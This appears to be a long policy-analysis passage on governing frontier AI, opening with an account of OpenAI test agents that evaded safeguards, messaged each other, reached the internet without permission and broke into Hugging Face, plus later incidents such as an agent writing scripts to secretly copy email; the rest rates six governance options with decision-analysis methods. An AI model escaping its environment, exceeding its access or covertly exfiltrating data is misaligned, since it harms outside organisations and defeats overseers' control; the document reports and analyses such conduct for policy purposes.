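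The test was a safety measure, but OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. An analyst should therefore count tests among the risky runs.

The barriers failed first, and monitoring also failed because OpenAI's system for reading a model's written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That probably makes the system look better than it is, since OpenAI improved it knowing what had happened.

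The longest delay was in people's response to the warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was, so they made repairs and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

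Hugging Face found the intrusion first, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. It announced its role on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began. It published its full account on 26 August, about three months after staff saw the first signs.

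Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out both the missed warnings in May and the company's response.

### The other disclosures

Anthropic took longer to disclose its own breaches. The Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September, OpenAI described six more incidents under a new disclosure scheme (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, it disclosed that an agent had written, but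 never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of episodes. Most are probably not breaches, and the count partly reflects how hard the companies are now looking. Nobody has published the number of runs, so an analyst can't tell whether serious incidents are becoming more or less frequent relative to use. Governments are poorly placed to find out. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

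### What the pauses show about voluntary control

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring increases the computing power needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

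OpenAI paused again in September. A research model had exploited a faulty configuration to get some access to the internet, and the company responded by halting training of its strongest models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

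No law required these sacrifices, and they are evidence that a company will sometimes stop even when money is at stake. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to include and when to resume, and the second escape came within weeks of the first pause. METR and Redwood also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

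OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the summer, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests. The new rule would be a great improvement if staff follow it, but outsiders currently can't check whether they do. The rule also works only if an alert is raised, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

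### Does competition weaken safety?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI risks a race to the bottom on safety, and Brundage made a similar point against Kreps. In the best-documented case, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the company's implied commitment to pause development if it could not keep a model's risks acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

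This is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. It kept its existing protections but dropped planned ones, including a commitment to guard its models against theft by the most capable states. It now only recommends that protection to the whole industry. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was set to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

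Rivals were only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Williams and Freund add that the promise to pause gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They were alarmed at first but decided that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, though they note that its new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also welcomes the honesty, but he thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever its own arguments satisfy it.

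Competition can also spread good practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and 11 companies have now done so. OpenAI's August pause is further evidence against the claim, because OpenAI had no agreement that others would stop too. The pause is limited evidence, though, since Anthropic also cut back some work that summer and OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment.

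The evidence fits the more modest claim that competition limits how much a company will give up for safety on its own. Two weeks is about a twelfth of the six-month lead over Chinese developers that Scher and colleagues estimated, whereas a one-year pause would be twice as long as that lead. Voluntary rules can therefore deliver safeguards that require fairly small sacrifices, such as better monitoring. Safeguards that require large ones, such as protection against the best state hackers, probably need rules that bind competitors as well.

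Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its main safety document now that its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. The revision will be another test of whether competition weakens safety. If the new thresholds are looser and the company cites its rivals, the case that it does will be much stronger.

### Who can order a stop

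| Option | Who can order a stop | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The developer; regulators in some cases | Auditors, with the access the developer allows |
| National project | The government that runs it | Perhaps a legislature or court; no rival |
| Threatened sabotage | Any rival able to disable the project | Foreign spies |
| Controls on spread | The exporting government, by cutting off chips or access | Licensing officials, who check customers |
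| Verified limits | National regulators and an international body | Inspectors, as far as current methods allow |
| Riding out | As under present rules | As under present rules |

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the American government can stop people from using a model, but the order did not restrict training, and it responded to a weakness that Anthropic says was minor. Whoever has the power to stop a model must be able to judge the danger, and the White House accord gives outsiders neither that power nor the staff to use it. The European Commission's powers over models on the market would not help much with a research model that never leaves the laboratory, like the one in July.

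When states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, a rival decides when to stop a project. The rival's spies may be able to estimate the project's progress but can learn much less about its safeguards, so the rival could easily disable a careful project and miss a reckless one. Sabotage could also cause an accident if it damaged the project's monitoring.

### One project or many

A national project would have a single owner, which would need fewer risky runs, could stop them all with one order and would have no domestic competitors. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes one in a given year is 9.6%. A single project four times as dangerous as any one of the companies would have an 8% chance, so it would still be safer overall.

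The calculation leaves out that separate companies can catch each other's failures. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents because it was a different organisation with its own security team and no reason to keep quiet. If one project ran every model, a flaw in its safeguards would affect them all at once, and fewer people could notice it. A government that considered the project vital to national security would also have strong reasons to keep an accident secret.

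Concentration creates a political danger too, because whoever controls the project controls the most capable AI in the country. Anthropic's policy recommends that every developer of the most advanced systems have controls that can restrain malicious insiders, including its chief executive. A national project would need similar controls on the head of government, who usually appoints the people who would have to enforce them. In a joint project, several governments would at least be watching each other, though the project would still be a single point of technical failure.

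Concentrating AI development is more attractive if a single accident could be irreversible, because then the number of places where one can happen matters most. If most accidents are survivable, it is better to have several developers who can detect and learn from each other's mistakes. A reasonable compromise is a small number of developers with one independent inspector who can stop any of them. Which danger deserves more weight depends on how likely an irreversible catastrophe is, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

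### Why estimates of catastrophic risk differ so much

Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if it is built soon. Amodei warned in September that a swarm like July's but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh think that misuse, false information and failures of critical systems are the most pressing concerns today, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

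These estimates partly answer different questions. An estimate for extinction will be lower than one for catastrophes of any kind, and an estimate for this century will be higher than one for this decade. Some people also assume that governments will respond in time, while others estimate what will happen if they don't. Before comparing two estimates, an analyst should establish which event and period each one covers and what policy response it assumes.

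Real disagreement remains after that, because a catastrophe requires several things to happen and small differences multiply. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Step | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within 20 years | 90% | 50% |
| Its goals conflict with human ones | 80% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail to contain it | 70% | 20% |
| People cannot recover | 80% | 20% |
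| All four | 40% | 0.4% |

The two people never differ by more than a factor of four on any step, yet their totals differ by a factor of 100.

Current evidence doesn't settle how large these risks are. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests don't prove that the risk is high. Longer studies take so long that more capable models are available before they finish. Both sides can also cite July's incident. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts it as a significant loss of control, since the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems. An optimist can reply that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and that Hugging Face contained them. The incident is strong evidence that barriers can fail, but much weaker evidence about whether a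 future system would have lasting goals that conflict with human ones.

The best way to use such a range is to find the level of risk at which a decision changes. Suppose a measure would halve the risk, but its downsides are 1% as bad as the catastrophe. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, so the pessimist should support it and the optimist should not. Monitoring that cuts the risk by only a tenth, but has downsides one hundredth as large as the first measure's, is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so both should support it. A government can adopt measures of the second kind at once and spend its research money on the steps that lead people to disagree about the first.

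Averaging the estimates is less useful because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 40% and 0.4% is about 20%, while the geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is 4%. A measure that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10% would look justified under the ordinary average but not under the geometric one.

### Rating the six options

The ratings cover only the conduct of those who hold frontier AI.

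| Option | If it works as supporters expect | With ordinary delay, error and cheating | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Fair | Poor | Medium | Companies have paused, but on their own terms |
| National project | Good | Poor | Low | One owner can stop everything, if it is willing |
| Threatened sabotage | Fair | Poor | Low | Slows projects without making them more careful |
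| Controls on spread | Fair | Poor | Medium | A longer lead helps only if developers use it for safety |
| Verified limits (as a halt) | Good | Fair | Low | Far fewer risky runs, and somebody outside can order a stop |
| Riding out | Poor | Poor | Medium | Leaves developers' conduct unchanged |

Two changes would improve current rules the most, and neither requires agreement with China. The first is a legal duty to report serious incidents within days. The second is a regulator with the staff and authority to stop a training run or an internal test.

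The national project has the widest gap between its two ratings because the outcome depends on whether it uses its lead to work on safety. If the lead were short, the government would face the same pressure that companies face now, and fewer outsiders would be able to object.

A halt does best because it reduces the number of risky runs and lets outsiders stop them. It rates no higher than "fair" on ordinary error because people would keep testing and using existing models, and a developer that cheated would work in secret, probably with worse safeguards. A joint project would rate slightly lower than a halt because it would continue frontier development, but higher than a national project if each member could order a stop.

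Faster progress would weaken the options that rely on learning from incidents more than it would weaken a halt. If a new generation of models arrives every few months, a three-month investigation produces lessons about systems the developer has already replaced.

Riding out rates poorly because it doesn't restrict the state's own developers. But a government that chose this strategy could still require monitoring of every high-risk test and give its regulator the power to stop any of them.

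## Combine the judgements without hiding the disagreements

Five separate judgements don't settle which option to choose. Someone still has to decide how much a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, and different rules for combining the same ratings can lead to different choices. The following example uses three invented options, with invented scores from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

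| Criterion | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability between major powers | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Behaviour in a crisis | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Capacity to act and defend | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Nonproliferation | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Risk control | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results. With weights w₁ to w₅ that total 1, an option with scores v₁ to v₅ gets

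V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅

P wins with equal weights, which give the averages in the table. If a defence ministry doubles the weight on capacity, Q leads by 6.0 to 5.83. Q overtakes P when capacity counts more than 1.8 times as much as each of the other criteria. An analyst who reports that threshold tells readers more than one who reports only the winner, because readers can decide whether they would weight capacity above or below it.

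The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, recommends swing weighting, in which people weight each criterion by how much it would matter to move from the worst level among the options to the best. It rejects the common practice of weighting criteria by how important they sound. Risk control sounds more important than almost anything else, but if every option would lead to about the same number of accidents, it should hardly affect the choice. Officials should therefore set the weights after they have seen the options, and set them again if the list changes.

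A weighted sum also assumes that the value of doing better on one criterion doesn't depend on the level of another. According to the guide, a practical sign that this assumption fails is that people asked to compare two criteria answer "it depends". They would often say so about AI. For example, delaying the spread of a hacking capability is worth much more to a country that uses the time to repair its software than to one that doesn't. One remedy is to merge the two criteria into a single question, such as how many months defenders would be exposed, before anyone assigns weights.

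### Minimum standards

A minimum standard rejects any option that scores below a set minimum on any criterion, however well it scores on the others. This prevents P's high scores from hiding its 3 on capacity. A minimum of 3 rejects R, which scores 2 for behaviour in a crisis. A minimum of 4 rejects all three options.

One point decides whether two options pass or none do, so the floor needs a justification independent of the scores. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), an earlier British manual, warns that such thresholds can be arbitrary. A floor is easier to defend if it sets a real-world requirement, for example that no single attack may leave a state unable to respond.

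Floors are most useful against harms that nothing could compensate for, such as nuclear war. But a government that rejects every alternative keeps present arrangements by default, and those may fail the floor too. A floor could easily rule out all six real options, since none would pass if it were set at "fair" on every criterion after allowing for ordinary delay, error and cheating.

### Striking out options that are worse on every count

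One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. An analyst can then drop the dominated option without choosing weights. According to the Department for Communities and Local Government, dominance is rare in practice. Even R, which has the lowest average score, is not dominated, because it beats P on capacity and beats Q on nonproliferation and risk control. But R can't have the highest weighted score. The midpoint between P's and Q's scores is at least as high as R's score on every criterion, so at least one of them outscores R whatever the weights.

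Among the real options, controls on spread and a halt both dominate threatened sabotage, whether everything works as supporters expect or there are ordinary failures. Present rules are harder to dismiss, because controls and a halt dominate them only if everything works as supporters expect. With ordinary failures, only riding out dominates present rules.

These results are less certain than they look. A scale with only three levels produces many ties and can hide large differences between two options rated "fair", so one option appears to dominate another more often than it should. The Government Analysis Function also warns against removing dominated options before considering their cost. The five criteria leave out money and political effort, and present rules require little of either. A government that rejects sabotage as a policy also still faces rivals who can carry it out.

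### Doing tolerably across many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each option in a large number of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to change the option so that it fails less often. A version with three invented futures shows the idea:

| Future | P | Q | R |
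|---|---|---|---|
| Every option works as its supporters expect | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| P fails | 2.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| AI progresses much faster than expected | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Largest regret | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

If a tolerable result means an overall score of at least 4, only R is tolerable in all three futures. Q has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one in the same future. Each of the three options has now ranked first under a defensible rule.

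R's success also shows that the method can hide a failure on a single criterion. R's overall score is tolerable in every future, but its crisis score fell below the floor of 3, so it was rejected when that floor was applied. An analyst can catch such failures by applying a minimum standard to each criterion within each future.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) take a similar approach to AI. They compare a nonproliferation regime, a verification-based regime and an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible. But they find that a variety of policies would be useful under all three, which helps a government that has to act before it knows which regime will prove feasible. The risk is that officials will adopt only measures that nobody opposes because they change very little.

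### Keep the words as words

If "good", "fair" and "poor" are converted into numbers and added up, the ranking can depend on which numbers are chosen. Suppose everything works as supporters expect. If good is worth 2, fair 1 and poor 0, controls on spread get 7 and a national project gets 6. If good is worth 4 instead, the national project gets 12 and controls get 11. Both conversions keep the three words in the right order, and no evidence supports choosing one over the other.

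The Department for Communities and Local Government's manual advised against using a scale of 0 to 100 unless a full numerical analysis would follow, because such scales wrongly suggest that the scores can be added. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) has since replaced that manual, but the reason for that advice still applies. The current guide still says the Treasury considers simple scoring and weighting unacceptable.

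Risk matrices, which are grids that sort dangers into categories of likelihood and harm, cause similar trouble. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with them. These include range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating, and risk inversion, in which a smaller risk gets a higher rating than a larger one. Suppose a matrix calls any likelihood above 25% "high" and treats anything from 100 to 1,000 deaths as the same level of harm. It then ranks a 26% chance of 110 deaths above a 24% chance of 900, although the expected number of deaths is less than a seventh as large.

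Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. That is good advice where the data exist, but informed people disagree about the probabilities for most questions about frontier AI. Verbal ratings are an acceptable substitute if nobody adds them up and each one comes with a level of confidence and the assumption it depends on.

### A ranking by difficulty and timing

An analyst can show how the best option changes with the facts, instead of scoring the options once. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), an article on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, does this for the three strategies common in writing on AI safety. It varies the difficulty of alignment and the time left until AI can fully replace a remote worker in any economically or scientifically relevant task.

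Cooperative development here includes heavy investment in protective technology, so it overlaps with present rules, verified limits and riding out. Strategic advantage corresponds to the national project, and a moratorium corresponds to the halt.

| Alignment | Less than 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | More than 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if very little time is left | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
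| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least if less than about ten years are left | Cooperative development |

The bottom row is based on the reasoning that it doesn't matter who builds an AI nobody can control. If decades remain, though, researchers may find a way to control it, so a moratorium now could be premature. A moratorium also appears in the top row because even controllable AI could arrive before society has prepared for its misuse.

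The ranking assumes a reader with no prior preference among the three strategies, which SammyDMartin and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The table therefore shows which way a change in the facts should move a reader's opinion. Someone who thinks a national project would cause a war can accept every cell in the table and still oppose such a project.

The argument about very short timelines is the least convincing. SammyDMartin and colleagues rule out cooperative development on such timelines because the incentives to race or cheat would be too strong. The same incentives would work against a moratorium, which would require states to give up more. They also accept that a moratorium takes time to negotiate and enforce, and that a failed one might be much worse than none because it would slow the most careful developers most. If AI were two years away, a moratorium might well be the best outcome,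 but it would not necessarily be the best option to attempt.

The two variables also leave out the size of the leader's advantage. According to Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, a bid for dominance can work only if the leader's methods spread slowly and the leader has either a large lead or AI that is easy to control. With a lead of about six months, strategic advantage looks much weaker than the left-hand column suggests, unless alignment turns out to be quick.

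Nobody knows which cell of the table the world is in, so SammyDMartin and colleagues favour cooperative development as the default. A government can move from it to either of the other strategies, while an arms race is hard to leave. This argument from flexibility is the most persuasive part of their comparison. But a moratorium gets harder each year that a government waits, because there are more chips to count and more capable models that people have already downloaded.

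### Whether states will agree, and whether they will comply

P's score of 6.4 assumes that P works. Suppose P is an agreement that could collapse after states have signed it, which would leave its score at 2.8. If p is the chance of success, P beats Q only when

6.4p + 2.8(1 − p) > 5.6

which requires p to be above about 78%. This treats Q as certain to work. If Q had a 10% chance of failing and falling to 4.0, P would need a chance of only about 73%.

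A low chance that states will sign P matters less than a low chance that they will comply with it. If a rival refuses P, the government can still choose Q and has lost only the effort of asking. Even a 5% chance of adoption could justify proposing P, provided that it would probably hold once signed and that the talks didn't delay Q. If P would probably collapse after signature, the government shouldn't sign it, however popular it is. Critics' claim that a halt is politically impossible may therefore be a good reason not to rely on one, but it isn't enough to rule out proposing it.

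In December 2024, SammyDMartin and colleagues judged cooperative development the easiest strategy to get adopted and a moratorium the hardest. Some of their evidence has since weakened. They counted American reporting requirements as progress towards cooperative development, but President Trump revoked those requirements in January 2025.

### Crises as openings for agreement

Political feasibility can also change suddenly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding international rules are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty, China can't accept outside access to its model weights, and governments lack the staff to check what companies tell them. Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding rules to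 become feasible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, and then only briefly.

They compare three earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2008 hit all the major economies at once, its causes were fairly well understood, and central banks and the G20 already existed to coordinate a response. It led to new international rules on bank capital. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries in a single day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks as a result, but the attack led to little international governance because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and did not leave a strong system in place for the next threat.

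They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is undeniable and falls on all major powers, experts in the field have authority, and institutions are already in place. Governments should therefore prepare draft treaties in advance, in separate parts that negotiators can combine to fit the event. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases, went through relatively quickly because a draft had been ready for years.

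The argument is plausible, but three cases chosen for their variety can't show how often crises lead to agreement. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test because it happened after the paper appeared. By the end of September there was a voluntary accord in Washington and a promised incident channel with Beijing, but no binding limit. That fits the paper's theory, because the harm fell mainly on one American company and no government had a treaty ready. It also fits the simpler theory that politicians respond to moderate harm with moderate measures.

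A crisis could just as easily push governments towards one of the more dangerous options. Participants in RAND's exercise about a worldwide attack by AI agents would have treated it as an act of war if China was responsible. If the next serious incident has a disputed origin, as COVID-19 did, the public may demand a national project or retaliation instead of a treaty. Waiting for a crisis would also fail as a plan if the first large one is irreversible.

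Chorev and Predd argue more modestly that some ideas that seem infeasible today will look urgent and obvious in hindsight. The September 11 attacks, for example, reversed President Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. An analyst can allow for this by recording what would have to happen for each option to become feasible, and how much of the option a government could prepare beforehand.

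### Which options help or block each other

A government can combine options, but the analyst has to rate the mixture as a new option, because it won't necessarily get the best rating of each part. For example, adding controls on spread to riding out would fix one of riding out's worst weaknesses, but controls aimed permanently at China would also affect the race.

Riding out can make verified limits easier to accept, because a state that can survive a rival's brief lead has less to fear from cheating and can tolerate inspections that miss some violations. But if the state disperses its data centres to protect them, inspectors have more sites to find and watch. Registering every new site with the inspectors would solve part of this problem, but it would also give a rival a list of targets. Threatened sabotage conflicts with riding out more directly, because it requires data centres to stay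 vulnerable.

Some options make others easier to adopt later. A domestic law that makes companies report serious incidents and large training runs gives a government information it can share with a rival, so stricter present rules can lead to verified limits. Export controls can also lead to them if the exporter is willing to trade the controls for restraint. A national project mostly rules out such limits, because the rival will probably have started its own by the time talks begin. Its supporters can reply that a country with a commanding lead could negotiate from a stronger position, but that requires the rival to accept staying behind.

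A halt needs a planned exit. If a treaty limited training but let computing power double every year, the first training run after a five-year halt could use 32 times as much computing power as the last run before the halt. SammyDMartin and colleagues call this a hardware overhang and warn that it could make progress abrupt when the halt ended. A treaty that also limits chips reduces the danger. Parikh suggests using a pause as a temporary measure while countries set up an international system of shared standards and inspections, which would at least give them something to build in the meantime.

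Parikh also mentions joint development within a dominant coalition. This might be easier to start than a worldwide project, but it would alarm outsiders as Belfield's partnership would, unless the coalition invited China before gathering most of the world's chips.

### The six options on five criteria

Each entry under "Judgement" in the table below has two ratings. The first assumes the option works as its supporters expect, and the second assumes ordinary delay, error and cheating. The last column gives the assumption that matters most to the judgement. The table lists verified limits as a halt, and its capacity ratings are for the two leading states.

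| Option | Criterion | Judgement | Confidence | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Stability | Fair; poor | Medium | Rivals don't mistake commercial competition for a bid for dominance |
| | Crisis | Fair; fair | Medium | Frontier AI stays spread over several companies and sites |
| | Capacity | Fair; fair | Medium | Somebody pays for repairs once AI has found the flaws |
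| | Nonproliferation | Fair; poor | Medium | Developers everywhere hold back dangerous model weights |
| | Risk control | Fair; poor | Medium | Companies still pause when pausing is expensive |
| National project | Stability | Poor until one side has won; poor | Medium | The rival would otherwise show some restraint |
| | Crisis | Poor until one side has won; poor | Medium | The rival believes the lead would be decisive |
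| | Capacity | Good; fair | Medium | No single attack can disable the project |
| | Nonproliferation | Good; fair | Low | The project doesn't spur foreign developers who publish weights |
| | Risk control | Good; poor | Low | The government spends its lead on safety |
| Threatened sabotage | Stability | Fair; poor | Low | States hold back instead of hiding their projects |
| | Crisis | Fair; poor | Low | Each side judges the other's progress correctly |
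| | Capacity | Fair; poor | Low | Essential services don't rely on exposed data centres |
| | Nonproliferation | Fair; poor | Low | Dangerous capabilities appear first in large, visible projects |
| | Risk control | Fair; poor | Low | Saboteurs can tell reckless projects from careful ones |
| Controls on spread | Stability | Fair; poor | Medium | The exporter lifts controls in return for restraint |
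| | Crisis | Fair; poor | Medium | The target doesn't expect to grow steadily weaker |
| | Capacity | Good; fair | Medium | Vetted defenders keep their access |
| | Nonproliferation | Good; fair | Medium | Controls cover chips, rented computing power and weights together |
| | Risk control | Fair; poor | Medium | Developers use a longer lead for safety |
| Verified limits | Stability | Good; poor | Low | Inspectors catch a breach before it brings a useful lead |
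| | Crisis | Good; poor | Low | Inspectors can settle accusations quickly |
| | Capacity | Fair; poor | Low | Repairs catch up during the halt |
| | Nonproliferation | Good; fair | Low | Better methods don't soon put frontier AI within reach of small groups |
| | Risk control | Good; fair | Low | Existing models are safe enough to keep using |
| Riding out | Stability | Fair; fair | Medium | A state can live with second place |
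| | Crisis | Good; fair | Medium | Rivals don't expect AGI to bring sudden dominance |
| | Capacity | Good; fair | Medium | New threats arrive slowly enough for defences to keep up |
| | Nonproliferation | Poor; poor | Medium | The state adds no controls on spread |
| | Risk control | Poor; poor | Medium | The state adds no rules for its own developers |

A few assumptions affect many rows of the table. If a short lead in AGI brought lasting dominance, riding out would lose its good crisis rating. A halt would also become more valuable if it worked and more dangerous if someone cheated. If inspectors could reliably confirm what a rival's chips had done, confidence in the halt would rise on several criteria. Research on verification would therefore change more of the table than another study of any single option.

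### Disagreements about facts and about values

Suppose two officials both prefer Q to P, one because of her values and the other because of a factual estimate. She doubles the weight on capacity, so she would prefer Q even if P were certain to succeed. He weights the criteria equally but gives P only a 60% chance of success. If a successful trial persuaded both that P had a 90% chance, he would switch to P, because its expected score would rise from 4.96 to 6.04, but she would still prefer Q.

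The same test works for the real options. The analyst asks whether two people would still disagree if they accepted the same forecast.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would China hold back if the United States did? | Fact | Restrict something visible for a limited time and watch China's budgets and chip orders |
| Would a lead in AGI last? | Fact | Measure how fast followers catch up and how soon armed forces benefit |
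| Can inspectors detect a forbidden training run? | Fact | Run trial inspections against a team that tries to cheat |
| How likely is an irreversible loss of control? | Fact, with little direct evidence | Find the level of risk at which the decision changes |
| How much benefit should people give up to avoid a small chance of extinction? | Value | Show which options win at different weights |
| How much do the interests of other countries count? | Value | Report effects on them separately |
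| How much surveillance is acceptable to enforce a halt? | Value | Put the limit to legislators before negotiations end |

Many arguments mix forecasts with value judgements. Someone who wants a national project because China might win the race is making a forecast about China, but is also judging how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with a shared catastrophe. People can also mistake an attitude to risk for a fact. Two people who both put the chance of disaster at 5% may disagree about whether to limit the harm in the worst case or maximise the average result, which no experiment will settle.

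The British Government Analysis Function advises that experts report how well each option performs and that decision-makers supply the preferences. One person may do both jobs, but should keep the two kinds of answer apart. Separating them is difficult with frontier AI, because many of the people who know the most work for companies that would gain or lose from the decision, or for organisations that already campaign for one of the options. The Department for Communities and Local Government recommended using expert judges with no stake in the outcome and, where there are none, checking whether the result changes when the scores do.

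When evaluators disagree about an option, it is better to print their separate ratings and the assumption they disagree on than to average the ratings. If one evaluator rates an option "good" and another rates it "poor", an average of "fair" is a judgement that neither holds. Averaging also hides the disagreement, which is what decision-makers most need to know about.
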